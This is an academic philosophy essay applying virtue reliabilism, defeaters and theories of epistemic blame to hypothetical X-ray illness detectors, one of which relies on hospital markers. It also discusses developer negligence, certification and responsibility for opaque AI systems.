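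This may be too high a standard for a tool. Doctors often have to act before they know what is wrong with a patient, and a 95% chance of infection is ample reason to isolate someone or order another test. How sure they need to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Punishing a company for a crash it didn't cause is a serious wrong, whereas an unnecessary second test usually is not.

Vandenburgh's claim is only about trusting an algorithm, by which he means treating its output as sufficient for belief. He recognises that people can instead use the output as one factor in a decision. A doctor who doesn't know that her patient is ill can still know that about 95% of C's "ill" outputs in Hospital One have been correct, and act on that probability.

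Even then, it matters to her which feature C relies on. The 95% figure applies only while the hospital's labelling stays the same, and she can't watch for changes in a labelling practice she doesn't know about. Under the nurses' practice, she may also count a patient's cough twice, once when she hears it and once when she reads C's output. An "ill" output from A would give her information about the patient's lungs that she couldn't get by listening to the cough.

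## Competence and credit for correct answers

In Hospital One, detectors A and C are right equally often, and the safety condition distinguishes them only for some patients. Virtue reliabilists look at why a given answer was right. When A correctly calls a patient ill, it does so because of how her lungs look, whereas C does so because somebody put a marker on her film.

### Sosa's archer and Greco's credit

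Sosa compares believing with shooting at a target. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, an overview of his work, explains that since 2007 he has assessed beliefs, like shots, in three ways. A shot is accurate if it hits the target, adroit if it is skilful, and apt if it hits because it is skilful. Suppose an archer shoots skilfully, but one gust blows her arrow off course and a second blows it back into the bullseye. Her shot is accurate and adroit but not apt, because it hit because of the wind rather than her skill.

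Similarly, a belief is accurate if it is true, adroit if it comes from a competence, and apt if it is true because of that competence. The woman with the stopped clock reads clocks competently and has a true belief, but she is right by coincidence. Sosa calls apt belief "animal knowledge". "Reflective knowledge" also requires an apt belief that the first belief is apt.

Sosa told Marshall (2016), in *The Virtue Epistemologists*, that a complete competence depends on skill, shape and situation. For an archer, skill is her lasting ability, shape is her condition at the time, such as how tired or alert she is, and situation includes distance and light. A good archer who is asleep keeps her skill but is in no shape to use it. Detector A's skill lies in its trained values. A hardware fault would put it in bad shape, and a blurred film would be a bad situation.

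Every skill fails in some conditions, so Sosa has to say which conditions count. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* reports that he thinks this depends partly on the conditions in which a society values good performance. People care how well someone sees when she is sober, alert and in good light, so her failures in the dark don't count against her eyesight.

John Greco similarly holds that knowledge is true belief that we can credit to the believer's ability. In his 2003 version, the believer deserves credit only if her ability is a salient part of the explanation of why her belief is true. Salience depends on what is unusual about the case and on what people want to know. In the stopped-clock case, the coincidence stands out, so the woman gets no credit. Anyone who knew how C worked and had to explain one of its correct answers would mention the marker first.

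### Finding markers and diagnosing illness

These theories suggest an argument against cue-driven successes:

1. To know that a patient is ill through a detector, the doctor needs an answer that is right because of a competence at telling who is ill.
2. C's correct answers are right because of a competence at finding markers.
3. Finding markers is not telling who is ill.
4. So the doctor can't know through C that a patient is ill.

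Harding and Sharadin describe a close parallel in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Kevin has to separate genuine Ming vases from forgeries. He sorts them by their condition, and in his sample the forgeries happen to be the battered ones. He reliably gets the right answers but doesn't seem able to detect forgeries.

A well-known philosophical example about chicken sexers makes the argument harder to defend. In the example, the sexers sort newly hatched chicks by sex very accurately and believe they go by sight, but they go by smell. (Real sexers inspect the chick's genital area.) Many philosophers, especially reliabilists, think the sexers know which chicks are male. That verdict fits the first premise, because the sexers have a competence at telling the sexes apart even though they misdescribe it. But it also implies that the doctor's false belief that C examines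 lungs isn't enough by itself to deprive her of knowledge.

The third premise needs more support. Smelling a chemical doesn't sound like telling the sex of a chick, and finding a pale patch doesn't sound like diagnosing an infection. If that difference in description disqualified C, it would also disqualify the chicken sexers, detector A and every radiologist.

The cues differ in how reliably they indicate the right answer across the cases the task covers. If the chicks' smell depends on their sex wherever they hatch, sorting them by smell is a way of telling the sexes apart. Markers indicate illness only where staff happen to put them on the films of sick patients. This difference supports the third premise for a detector that has to work in both hospitals, but supports it less if C is meant for Hospital One alone.

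### Competence relative to one hospital

A defender of C could challenge the second and third premises together by arguing that, in Hospital One, finding markers is a way of telling who is ill. Competence is always relative to a situation. For example, we don't call an archer incompetent because she would miss in a hurricane.

Harding and Sharadin allow for "deployment-specific" abilities, which a model has in the environment where people use it. If Kevin has memorised which vases are genuine, he has no general ability to detect forgeries, but he could still identify them for an auctioneer who handles only those vases.

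However, their definition of a capability doesn't clearly favour C. Roughly, a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed when it "tries". A model "tries" to do a task, in a sense that doesn't require a will, if the best explanation of its output is that the output is directed at the task. They suggest checking that the output changes when something relevant to the task changes and stays the same when only irrelevant things change. C fails both checks because it ignores changes in the lungs and responds to changes in the marker.

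Whether a model has a deployment-specific ability depends only on how it responds to changes it could encounter in use. C encounters such changes in Hospital One, where 100 of the 2,000 patients have films with a marker that conflicts with their condition. So even there, "C is finding markers" predicts its outputs better than "C is diagnosing illness". In a hospital where the marker always matched the illness, both descriptions would predict the same output for every film, and C could count as having the ability there.

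Oddly, though, C trivially satisfies the condition in this definition, because a model that never "tries" never tries and fails. Harding and Sharadin advise caution when a model "tries" in only a narrow range of cases, but to exclude C they would need to require a minimum number of attempts.

Sosa would presumably call C's competence in Hospital One poor at best. He told Marshall that an archer who shot only at targets a foot away would be very reliable but unimpressive, because narrowness, like unreliability, can make a competence worse.

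But this archer at least aims the arrow herself. Good light only helps an archer see the target, whereas the nurses who mark coughing patients do part of the diagnosis for C. Sosa quotes Aristotle's remark that someone can produce a grammatical sentence by chance or under another person's supervision, but is proficient only if she produces it from her own knowledge of grammar. When the nurses mark patients, C is more like the supervised speaker than like an archer in good light.

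### Temp and the hidden helper

Perhaps C would be good enough if its answers were completely safe. Pritchard's 2012 example of Temp (a different case from Truetemp) shows that safety does not require competence.

In an example Pritchard discusses, Temp forms beliefs about the temperature of his room by reading a thermometer on the wall. The thermometer is broken and its readings fluctuate at random, but whenever Temp looks at it, a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are therefore true and safe, meaning that they could not easily have been false. Pritchard nevertheless denies that Temp knows the temperature, because the room is being made to match the reading, when the reading should depend on the room's temperature. He concludes that knowledge requires a true belief that is safe and also owes enough to the believer's cognitive ability.

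In a medical version, a detector would display "ill" or "healthy" at random before a patient enters the room. A clerk who has seen the laboratory results would then send in a patient who fits the answer. The detector would be right more often than A, and its answers would be safe, but it would have no competence at diagnosis.

Suppose instead that a careful nurse who has seen the laboratory results marks the films of exactly the patients who are ill. C's answers would again be safe, and this time they would depend on the patients' condition. The doctor might know that her patient is ill, much as she could from a note from the nurse. But the competence would belong to the laboratory and the nurse, and C would only pass on their result.

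### Successes of an unreliable competence

Detector B has the opposite problem, because it reads the lungs but is wrong about a quarter of its patients. In the interview with Marshall, Sosa imagines the huntress Diana taking a long shot in the dark while drunk. If the arrow hits because of her extraordinary dexterity, the shot can be apt, even though taking it was a bad choice. If B calls a patient ill because of the infection in her lungs, its answer may also be apt. If justification again requires 90% reliability, a doctor who accepts this answer could have animal knowledge without a justified belief.

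Sosa can explain why this still seems unsatisfactory. He distinguishes a judgement from a guess, such as a quiz contestant's answer. Someone who judges aims to be right through competence, so she should suspend judgement when the risk of failure is too high. Like Diana, a doctor who accepts B's answer at face value takes too great a risk. The doctor may have the lowest grade of knowledge, but she lacks the higher ones.

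Some of B's correct answers may not be apt. Suppose B reads half the films perfectly and guesses on the rest. Half its guesses would succeed, so it would be right about 75% of the time. Of its 1,500 correct answers about 2,000 patients, 1,000 would be apt and 500 would be lucky, and the doctor could not tell which were which. If B instead reads every film with slight noise, its correct answers do not divide into these two groups.

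It is also uncertain whether Sosa can count the noisy detector's successes as apt. According to *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective*, he rejects ordinary safety as a condition on knowledge, partly because we could easily have been dreaming. But according to the same overview, aptness implies a limited form of safety. The belief must be true in close cases where the person forms it using the same skill, in similar shape and a similar situation. If B's errors are random, the same skill in the same conditions could have produced "ill" for a healthy patient, so B's correct answers fail this limited condition too.

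Sosa could reply that each error is a lapse in B's shape, like a moment of inattention. This reply is reasonable if the lapses have a separate cause, such as a faulty memory chip. It seems evasive if B is simply a noisy detector, and it is hard to reconcile with the aptness of a drunken shot in the dark.

Someone can still have a competence and fail often. In baseball, a batter who gets a hit three times in ten is excellent. But the successes must be partly due to the ability. Harding and Sharadin imagine UNIFORM, a program that ignores its input and chooses each piece of its output at random. It could produce any correct answer by luck, but it would have very few abilities. B clearly does better than chance, since it scores 75% where guessing would score 50%.

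How much better than chance a competence must be depends on the task and the standard of comparison. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes "anthropofabulation", Buckner's name for the bias of judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. For example, researchers may expect a language model to make almost no grammatical errors while excusing the slips of human speakers. To judge whether B can read lungs, a hospital should therefore compare it with radiologists reading the same films. That comparison wouldn't settle whether B is reliable enough to use, since the radiologists might also do badly.

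### Whose competence it is

So far we have credited the detectors with the successes, but the doctor holds the belief. Jennifer Lackey's best-known objection to Greco, published in 2007, concerns beliefs we get from other people. In her example, Morris arrives at the railway station in Chicago and asks the first adult he sees for directions to the Sears Tower. The passer-by knows the city extremely well and gives perfect directions, and Morris believes them. Morris seems to know where the tower is, but the passer-by's ability explains why Morris is right. If knowing something requires deserving credit for being right, much of what we learn from others isn't knowledge.

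Greco answered with the example of a football player who receives a brilliant pass and kicks the ball into an open goal. The passer may deserve more credit, but the scorer deserves some because he used his own ability. He would deserve none if the ball had bounced in off his head while he wasn't looking. Sosa similarly holds that a belief can be apt through a social competence that lies only partly in the believer, as a touchdown pass in American football depends on the whole team.

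Lackey replied in 2009 that if credit is so easy to earn, people in Gettier cases will earn it too. Henry, who looks at the one real barn among the façades, seems to contribute at least as much as Morris. Sosa can accept this. *Sosa's Epistemology in Perspective* says that by 2021 he held that such a person has even reflective knowledge. Lackey's dilemma remains serious for those who are sure that Henry doesn't know he is looking at a barn.

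Adding a detector makes the problem worse. Two doctors who check the test report, confirm the patient's name and accept the detector's output use the same abilities, even if one has detector A and the other has detector C. Virtue reliabilists can therefore credit the two differently only if they count competence that lies outside the doctors.

Some of that competence might belong to the developers. A's developers aimed to build a detector that reads lungs, and they succeeded. C's developers, if they had the same aim, built one that is right in Hospital One because of other people's labelling, just as the archer's arrow hit the target because of the wind. But crediting the developers doesn't explain why a detector is right about one patient and wrong about another, because their contribution was the same in both cases.

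Sosa's social competence seems more promising, since A, its developers and the doctor could share a competence at diagnosis. But under the nurses' practice, Hospital One may have a shared competence too. A nurse notices a cough and marks the film, C registers the marker, and the doctor believes that the patient is ill. This chain starts from a symptom and usually ends in a true belief. If the doctor gains knowledge through it, the nurse deserves much of the credit, and C deserves little or none, since it only relays what she noticed. The lettering in the Covid-19 datasets had no comparable chain behind it, because nobody had used the letters to record a symptom.

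Greco later explained how knowledge is passed on in terms of joint agency, with speaker and hearer acting together. This account would cover the nurse if she meant her marker to inform the doctor, but it is harder to apply to a detector, which doesn't cooperate with anyone in that sense.

Whether a system is competent also depends on what counts as part of it. Harding and Sharadin identify a language model with the function that its trained parameters compute. They treat the prompt and the method for choosing words from the model's scores as background conditions. They admit that this boundary is largely conventional, and suggest that anything held fixed in every evaluation can sensibly count as part of the model.

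If we extend this rule to hospitals and test C only in Hospital One, the labelling practice counts as part of the system, and the nurses' competence counts as C's. If we also tested C in Hospital Two, the practice would no longer count as part of the system. A hospital that buys C gets only the detector, so the narrower boundary, which excludes the labelling practice, is the useful one for deciding whether to buy it.

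### Failures that hide a competence

Sosa's distinction between skill and the conditions for using it resembles an older one from linguistics. In 1965, Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, the knowledge behind an ability, from performance, what someone does on a given occasion. A native speaker who accidentally says "swimmed" still knows the past tense of "swim". Chomsky's competence is closest to Sosa's skill.

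Firestone (2020), in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, argues that researchers should distinguish performance from competence in machines too. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at an object that floats without support. Their poor hand control had hidden what they knew. In other cases, removing the obstacle confirms the lack of competence. Researchers taught the chimpanzee Nim Chimpsky sign language because a chimpanzee's vocal tract might be unsuited to speech, but he still failed to master the grammar.

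Machines also face obstacles of this kind. Image classifiers must choose a label from a fixed list, which makes it less absurd that they confidently label some patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle". When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from such labels, the participants' answers matched the networks' more often than chance would predict.

Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, define competence as a system's computational capacity to meet a standard under ideal conditions, without reference to knowledge. They describe three kinds of obstacle that can hide competence in a language model, including extra demands in the test and too little computation. In the first case, a model may fail when a researcher asks which of two sentences is better, yet assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. In the second, an experimental model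 given only a few internal steps preferred "jars" to "glow sticks" as the things too big for the jars, but preferred "glow sticks" when it had more steps.

The third obstacle is interference inside the model. Some small networks learn a general method for a kind of addition while still relying partly on memorised answers, which disrupt the method until they fade. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives an example of the first obstacle. A model that can't give answers in the format required by a test about other people's false beliefs may still show the ability to reason about those beliefs in the probabilities it gives to different answers.

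One of the mixed detectors introduced earlier has a hidden competence of this sort. It weighs a marker against a lung reading, but its verdict always agrees with the marker, so nobody could tell it from C by its verdicts alone. But its confidence varies with the lung reading, and someone who saw both the marker and the confidence could recover that reading.

This competence doesn't make the detector's correct verdicts on marked films apt, because it doesn't explain them. The verdict on a marked film would be "ill" whatever the lungs looked like. Virtue reliabilists therefore need to know which ability produced an answer as well as which abilities the system has.

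If any failure could be blamed on performance, no failure would show that a system lacked a competence. Millière and Rathkopf limit this excuse by asking whether the failure comes from the parts of the system that explain its successes or from some other part. By this standard, B's noisy lung reading limits its competence. The detector that reads the lungs well on 60% of films and follows the marker on the rest has a good competence, which its shortcut bypasses.

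Firestone seems to excuse too much in one example. Networks that classify a cat with an elephant's skin as an elephant learn to go by shape if their training images make texture useless. He infers that they could have used shape all along but had no need to. However, further training changes a network's values, and Harding and Sharadin would count the result as a different model. Firestone's own example of missing competence is an English speaker who doesn't understand Mandarin, yet she could learn it. Likewise, if C learned to read lungs after retraining on better films, that wouldn't show that it had the competence before.

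A competence also doesn't have to work the way a human one does. Millière and Rathkopf call it "mechanistic chauvinism" to dismiss a model's solution just because people solve the problem differently. They would credit a network that had learned an unfamiliar but general method of addition, but not one that looked up memorised sums. C falls between the two because its rule works on films it wasn't trained on, and so doesn't rely on memory, but is general only as a way of finding markers.

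### Artificial virtues

A few philosophers describe such abilities in AI systems as virtues, in the old sense of excellent dispositions. Ohlhorst, in *Virtues for AI*, finds that most of this work concerns moral virtue and very little concerns virtues of knowing. He separates reliabilist virtues, which are dispositions to get good results, from responsibilist virtues such as curiosity and intellectual humility, which involve good motives. He thinks Sosa's theory fits neural networks best because it defines a competence as a disposition to succeed and doesn't require full human agency.

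Ohlhorst makes only modest claims for actual systems. A medical system trained on certain kinds of X-ray may give an arbitrary answer if given a photograph of the Teletubbies, because it is not sensitive to its own limitations. He thinks chatbots such as ChatGPT, Bing and Bard are at best virtuous at producing language, since they are designed to produce plausible text rather than true text.

His claim about chatbots relies too heavily on how developers train them. In *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) use the term "redescription fallacy" for the inference that a model trained to predict words can do nothing else. Further training gives models other functions, and learning to predict text can also produce new abilities. Millière and Buckner also warn that models can succeed by exploiting shallow patterns in a test, so what a given model can do remains an empirical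 question.

Van Eyghen (2025), in *AI algorithms as (un)virtuous knowers*, argues that AI systems could surpass people in unbiased perception and in avoiding stereotypes, though probably not in creativity or intellectual autonomy. He reaches this conclusion by treating virtue as behaviour like that of a virtuous person, which makes the range of behaviour very important. For example, C behaves much like a careful radiologist in Hospital One but not in Hospital Two.

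*Deep Learning and Knowledge* (2024) reports Jun Otsuka's view that deep learning models already have some form of Sosa's animal knowledge, though perhaps not reflective knowledge. This view assumes that a network can have something like beliefs. The paper instead contrasts knowing how to do something with knowledge that has a rationale, using an example from Leibniz. Ancient peoples always saw day and night alternate within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to conclude that this happened everywhere, because the rule fails on the Arctic islands of Nova Zembla. An astronomer who knows why the rule usually holds also knows where it fails, just as someone who knew about the nurses' practice could predict that C would fail in Hospital Two.

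The paper suggests testing whether someone knows how to do something by asking her to do it. C would pass such a test in Hospital One, so the result would depend on where the test took place. The paper also says that a person who fails must give up her claim to know how, and it mentions the gymnast Simone Biles, who lost her ability to perform her vaults at the Tokyo Olympics and later "regained" her knowledge. Sosa could say more simply that she had kept her skill but was in the wrong shape to use it.

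Ohlhorst also adopts Sosa's idea of auxiliary virtues, which put other competences in a position to work well. Ohlhorst's example is a plugin that makes ChatGPT check its answers against Wikipedia before displaying them. A comparable addition to C might withhold C's verdicts on films from an unfamiliar hospital. That would protect patients in Hospital Two, but C would still be wrong about the same 100 patients in Hospital One.

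## When users and developers are justified, excused or to blame

Suppose a doctor in Hospital Two starts to use detector C after reading that it is right 95% of the time. The figure is accurate for Hospital One's films, but the report she read doesn't mention that it comes from there. In her own hospital, C is right only half the time. If we judge C's reliability by its record in her hospital, her beliefs about her patients are unjustified, yet it would seem harsh to blame her for this.

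Goldman's 1988 paper *Strong and Weak Justification* draws a distinction that may fit her. A belief is strongly justified if a reliable process produced it and nothing undermines it. A weakly justified belief comes from an unreliable process, but the believer is not at fault. Roughly, she must not think the process is unreliable, she must have no reliable way of finding out that it is, and no method she trusts would lead her to think it unreliable if she used it. Goldman's example is a member of a prescientific culture who predicts the outcome of a battle from the signs of the zodiac. His method is unreliable, but nobody around him knows about statistics or experiments, so he could hardly have discovered this.

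The doctor has better means of checking, because she can compare C's outputs with laboratory results. If she compared them for 20 patients, a detector that was right 95% of the time would make five or more errors in about 0.3% of such checks, whereas C would make that many in more than 99% of them. Her beliefs may be weakly justified on her first morning with C, before any results have come back, but they aren't even weakly justified if she has the results and never looks at them.

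### The demon's victim

Goldman also used weak justification to answer the new evil demon problem, which Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen raised in the early 1980s. In this problem, a powerful demon gives someone experiences exactly like yours, but nothing she seems to see exists. Her perceptual beliefs are almost all false, so reliabilism seems to imply that they are unjustified. But she reasons as carefully as you do from the same experiences, and many people think she is as justified as you are. Goldman answered that her beliefs are weakly but not strongly justified.

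The doctor in Hospital Two, who has read the same report as a colleague in Hospital One, is in a milder version of this position. Anyone who thinks the demon's victim is fully justified has the same reason to think both doctors are.

Timothy Williamson and Clayton Littlejohn hold stricter views than Goldman. On Williamson's view, people should believe only what they know, so a false belief always breaks the rule. *Epistemic Blame*, a survey of recent work, calls views of this kind radical externalism because they imply that no false belief is justified. On such views, even a doctor who relies on detector A has an unjustified belief whenever A is wrong.

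Radical externalists make this less harsh by saying that a person can have an excuse for an unjustified belief. The survey compares two people with false beliefs, one who was thinking wishfully and one who was carefully deceived. Neither is justified, but only the wishful thinker is to blame. Williamson treats the demon's victim similarly. Someone disposed to believe only what she knows would believe the same things in the victim's situation, so the victim's errors don't reveal a bad disposition.

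Critics, including Cohen and Juan Comesaña, object that excusing the victim is not enough. Her beliefs seem to be exactly what her experiences support, whereas someone brainwashed by a cult, whom we might also excuse, would have irrational beliefs. Littlejohn replies by separating excuses from exemptions. The brainwashed person is exempt from blame because her ability to reason was damaged. An excuse, in his sense, applies to someone who reasoned well but went wrong because of her circumstances.

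Given that distinction, much of the disagreement is about the word "justified". Both sides can agree that the demon's victim reasons well but doesn't know what she thinks she knows. But reliabilists have an independent reason not to agree fully with Williamson and Littlejohn. If every false belief is unjustified, "unjustified" no longer distinguishes a good detector's occasional error from the errors that C makes on half the films in Hospital Two.

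### What the doctor hears about the marker

Suppose somebody tells the doctor in Hospital Two that C follows a marker unrelated to illness there. She now has a defeater, which is information that removes or weakens the justification a belief would otherwise have. The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds. A negative laboratory test would be a rebutting defeater, because it is evidence that the patient is healthy. The news about the marker is an undercutting defeater, because it takes away her reason for thinking that the patient is ill without giving her a reason to think that he is healthy. If she keeps accepting C's outputs, she no longer has an excuse.

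It isn't obvious how a reliabilist should explain this, because the news doesn't change how often C is right. Goldman could appeal to his 1979 requirement about other available processes, since taking account of the news is a reliable process that would have led her to drop the belief. Beddor objected in 2015 with the case of a man who sees a tree and believes that it is there. The man is also very good at working out what the sceptic Peter Unger would advise, and whenever he does so he follows the advice. Unger would advise him to suspend judgement about everything, so a reliable process that would have made him drop his belief is available, but his belief is plainly justified. Reliabilists seem to need some notion of a good reason for doubt, and Goldman had hoped to explain justification without such notions.

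A doctor may also lack a defeater that she ought to have. Suppose she hears nothing about the marker but knows that C's score comes from another hospital. She could have asked the developers for an outside test. Some philosophers, including Sanford Goldberg, hold that evidence a person should have had can defeat her justification even though she doesn't have it. Others, including Richard Feldman, hold that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the believer has. On Feldman's view, a doctor who should have looked further has inquired badly, but her belief may still be justified.

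In Hospital Two this dispute makes little difference to a reliabilist, who already counts the doctor's beliefs as unjustified. Her failure to ask for a test affects only whether she has an excuse. The dispute matters more in Hospital One, where C is right 95% of the time. If a doctor there should have asked for a test that would have shown that C fails elsewhere, then on Goldberg's view her beliefs may be unjustified, even though they would otherwise have been justified.

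Her duty to ask does not depend on what she would have learned. If the only outside test available had come from a third hospital with the same labelling habits as Hospital One, it would have confirmed the 95%. She would still have been careless not to ask, but there would have been no defeater to find.

Finally, suppose a doctor in Hospital One hears that C relies on a marker, while C stays as accurate there as before. BonJour's Maud is in a similar position. Like Norman, she is a reliable clairvoyant, but she ignores a great deal of scientific evidence from her friends and relatives that clairvoyance is impossible. Most philosophers think that her beliefs are unjustified. If the doctor knows only that C relies on a marker, she can't tell whether the marker means anything, so she should stop trusting C even though it would have stayed accurate. If she has also seen this month's laboratory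 results, and the marker still matches 95% of them, she has good reason to dismiss the doubt and can go on using C.

A defeater doesn't have to be true, either. If a doctor hears from a colleague she has every reason to trust that detector A responds to the marker, she should doubt A too, even though it actually responds to the lungs.

A user can also be careless and still form beliefs reliably. Imagine a doctor who chose detector A because she liked the brochure, without looking for any evidence that it worked. The beliefs she forms using A are true 95% of the time, so they are justified on Goldman's basic principle. But she would have accepted C just as readily, or a detector no better than a coin toss. A reliabilist could therefore describe her process as "believing whichever detector has the nicest brochure" and count it as unreliable, which brings back the generality problem. She is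 to blame for how she chose the detector under either description.

### Blame for a belief

The kind of blame involved is less clear. The doctor puts patients at risk, which is reason enough to blame her morally. But many philosophers think there is also epistemic blame, directed at a failing in belief, inquiry or assertion as such. In an example from *Epistemic Blame*, Susan blames her colleague Max for reading only unreliable tabloids to find out about Prince Harry's love life. Max has done nothing immoral, but he has inquired badly.

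In a hospital case of the same kind, the doctor's belief could not affect any patient. Suppose a doctor knows about the marker but, out of curiosity, runs C on some old films from Hospital Two and believes every output. The patients went home long ago and nothing depends on what she thinks, so if her colleagues can blame her for anything, it is for believing the outputs.

Blaming the doctor is supposed to involve more than rating her poorly. On the traditional view, it also involves an emotion such as resentment or indignation. But few colleagues would resent her beliefs about old films, and people can blame someone without feeling much, as when they read about a burglary. On Jessica Brown's account, which relies on a desire instead, a colleague blames the doctor if he believes that she has culpably believed badly, wishes that she hadn't, and is disposed as a result to reproach her, ask for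 her reasons or feel upset. The difficulty is that a rival could be delighted by her mistake, and so not wish she had avoided it, yet still blame her.

Boult (2020), in *There is a Distinctively Epistemic Kind of Blame*, starts from the fact that people depend on one another for information. We expect others to be trustworthy sources, and we intend to take their word unless we have good reason not to. To blame the doctor is to judge that she has fallen short of this expectation and to change our attitude accordingly, for instance by no longer taking her word about X-rays. On this account, blame doesn't require anger and is very common. Boult accepts that a shopper blames a cashier if she notices a lapse in his reasoning and trusts him a little less as a result.

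The excused doctor in Hospital Two is a useful test of the account. Once her colleagues find out about C, they should stop relying on her diagnoses too, although nobody thinks she was careless. Boult could reply that a loss of trust is blame only when it responds to a judgement that she herself fell short. That seems right, but then the judgement, rather than the loss of trust, accounts for most of the difference between blame and caution.

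Smartt argued in 2024 that epistemic blame doesn't exist. One of his arguments is that people rarely feel or desire much when they notice that somebody's beliefs are badly supported. Piovarchy replies in *Scepticism About Epistemic Blame Scepticism* that people blame only when they care. Someone who is tired of politics may feel nothing about the latest scandal, but the politicians may still be just as blameworthy.

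Smartt also argues that ordinary evaluation makes blame redundant. Calling the doctor's belief irrational already warns her colleagues not to rely on her and pressures her to improve. Piovarchy points out that calling an act wrong also pressures people, yet nobody concludes that moral blame is redundant. People can also say that they will no longer rely on someone but don't blame him, which would be puzzling if blame were only a judgement of reliability.

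Smartt also worries that if there is a special blame for bad beliefs, there might be one for bad art, imprudence or even breaches of office-furniture norms. Piovarchy thinks this worry threatens Brown's and Boult's accounts but not his own, on which blame serves to uphold norms that a community needs and treats as authoritative. Communities depend on reliable informants but not on rules about office furniture.

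These replies show that blaming differs from evaluating, but they are less convincing as evidence that a purely epistemic form of blame is common. In the case of the old films, the doctor's colleagues seem likely only to think poorly of her reasoning and trust her somewhat less. The question matters little for doctors who treat patients, because they can be morally blamed anyway. It matters more to Williamson and Littlejohn, since their defence requires that people can have excuses for false beliefs that harm nobody.

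### Users, stakes and certificates

Whether a user is careless depends partly on what they can be expected to understand. In *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, Schmidt and Blatt (2026) discuss a rescue robot that labels the objects it recognises, for example "door, 100%". An inexperienced operator may conclude that there is certainly a door, while someone who knows the system's limits will be more cautious. The same output can therefore contribute to a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in another. Schmidt and Blatt criticise computational reliabilism for attributing reliability to the computation alone, and conclude that reliability should be assessed relative to the user.

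The robot also maps radiation, but its map is meant only for radiation from solid objects. A police officer who doesn't know this may believe that a contaminated laboratory is safe. Training the officer would make the process more reliable without changing the robot.

Schmidt and Blatt also think that the required success rate rises with the moral stakes. In a well-known example they use, a driver remembers that his bank opens on Saturdays and decides to come back the next day. We may be willing to say he knows it will be open if a mistake would cost him a small fine, but not if it would be disastrous. By the same reasoning, the 90% threshold used so far might be too low for a deadly disease. At a threshold of 96%, neither A nor C would give anyone justified beliefs, even in Hospital One.

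Awkwardly, this means that a doctor could lose her justification because her patient had become frailer, although her evidence and her detector had not changed. The alternative is that high stakes affect only how much she should check before she acts. Schmidt and Blatt acknowledge that philosophers disagree about this.

Most users can't assess a detector themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to do it. The developers would have to give the certifier a "construction model", which lists the system's main parts, the important design choices, the problems the developers foresee and what they have done about them. C's developers could not have listed the marker rule if they didn't know about it. But their design choices could include the sources of the training films. If the list showed that the films of ill and healthy patients came from different places, as in the Covid-19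 datasets, a competent certifier would know what to look for. A doctor who relied on the certificate would have a good excuse if it turned out to be wrong, but the certifier might not have one.

### Negligence in testing

A developer is negligent if she takes less care than a reasonable person in her position would. The care required depends on how foreseeable the problem was and how easily she could have tested for it. The developers of the Covid-19 detectors had some warning, because Zech and colleagues had shown in 2018 that a pneumonia detector could recognise which hospital a film came from. The shortage of films early in the pandemic partly excuses developers for combining two sources in a dataset, but it would not excuse selling a detector to hospitals without telling them where the training films came from.

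Whether developers are negligent doesn't depend on how well their detector turns out to work. If A's developers tested it only on films from Hospital One, they took the same risk as C's developers and were lucky. A's users have justified beliefs in both hospitals, but its developers don't deserve credit for making sure of that, because they never tested A on films from the other hospital.

The duty to test continues after a hospital installs the system. Vallor, Wu, Andrew Smart and two co-authors advise anyone who trusts a model for its reliability to check periodically that it still fits the people it serves. If a manager in Hospital One learned that the nurses were about to change their labelling and ordered no new test, the manager would be at fault even if C had passed every earlier test.

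Such a manager may hold no beliefs about any patient. Boult (2024) argues in *Epistemic Complicity* that people can still be responsible for others' epistemic failings. He starts with a case in which Jim's 10-year-old son forgets to secure the lid of the rubbish bin and raccoons make a mess of the neighbour's yard. The mess is more directly the boy's fault, but the neighbour can fairly hold Jim accountable. Boult bases epistemic complicity on a person's causal contribution to the failing. On that view, a manager who bought C without asking for an outside test, and told the doctors to rely on it, could be more to blame for their unjustified beliefs than the doctors are.

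### Whether anyone can answer for an opaque system

Koskinen (2023), in *We Have No Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science*, doubts that anyone can take full responsibility for a system of this kind. In scientific research, nobody can check everything that colleagues do, so scientists have to trust one another, by which she means more than relying on one another. A colleague who fakes data betrays our trust, whereas an instrument that breaks only disappoints us. Scientists can still use instruments they don't understand, because they can trust somebody who understands the instrument and takes responsibility for it.

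Koskinen argues that there is no such person for many AI systems. She describes these systems as "essentially opaque", Paul Humphreys's term for processes that human beings could never know in every relevant detail, and concludes that reliance on them is blind. One of her examples is a small printed patch that Brown and colleagues designed in 2018. To a person it looks like a jumble of colours, but image classifiers labelled pictures containing it "toaster", whatever else they showed. Testing can expose such weaknesses and show that a system usually works, but in Koskinen's view this supports only reliance, not trust.

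Peters (2024), in *Science Based on Artificial Intelligence Need not Pose a Social Epistemological Problem*, points out that many machine-learning models are not opaque and that simpler models often perform as well as opaque ones. His main reply to Koskinen is that a person can take responsibility for a system if she can design, monitor and control it so that it follows accepted procedures and works reliably. Koskinen assumes that she must understand everything relevant that happens inside it. Peters notes that parents answer for the damage their three-year-old does, although they don't understand how his brain works. Researchers don't fully understand their own thinking either, so if responsibility required full understanding, they couldn't take responsibility for their own conclusions. Peters also worries that Koskinen's argument lets developers off too easily, since they chose how to build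 and test their products.

The example of the parents is weaker than it looks, because they may have to pay for a broken window without being to blame for it. Control is a better basis for blame, and C's developers had it. They could not have followed every calculation in the network, but they could have covered the markers or tried films from another hospital. Opacity excuses them only for faults that no reasonable test would have found. Such faults may exist, so a detector could harm patients even though everyone involved had taken proper care, as can happen with a new drug.

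### Justifying the decision to the patient

What happens to a patient may not be justified even if the detector is reliable and its developers were careful. Vallor and Wu accept that reliability can justify believing a model's output even when nobody can explain the output. They note that an expert birdwatcher is justified in identifying a flycatcher at a glance, although he can't describe exactly how he does it. But they deny that reliability alone morally justifies a decision with serious consequences for someone. In their view, the person affected must also be able to contest the decision, and somebody must be accountable for it.

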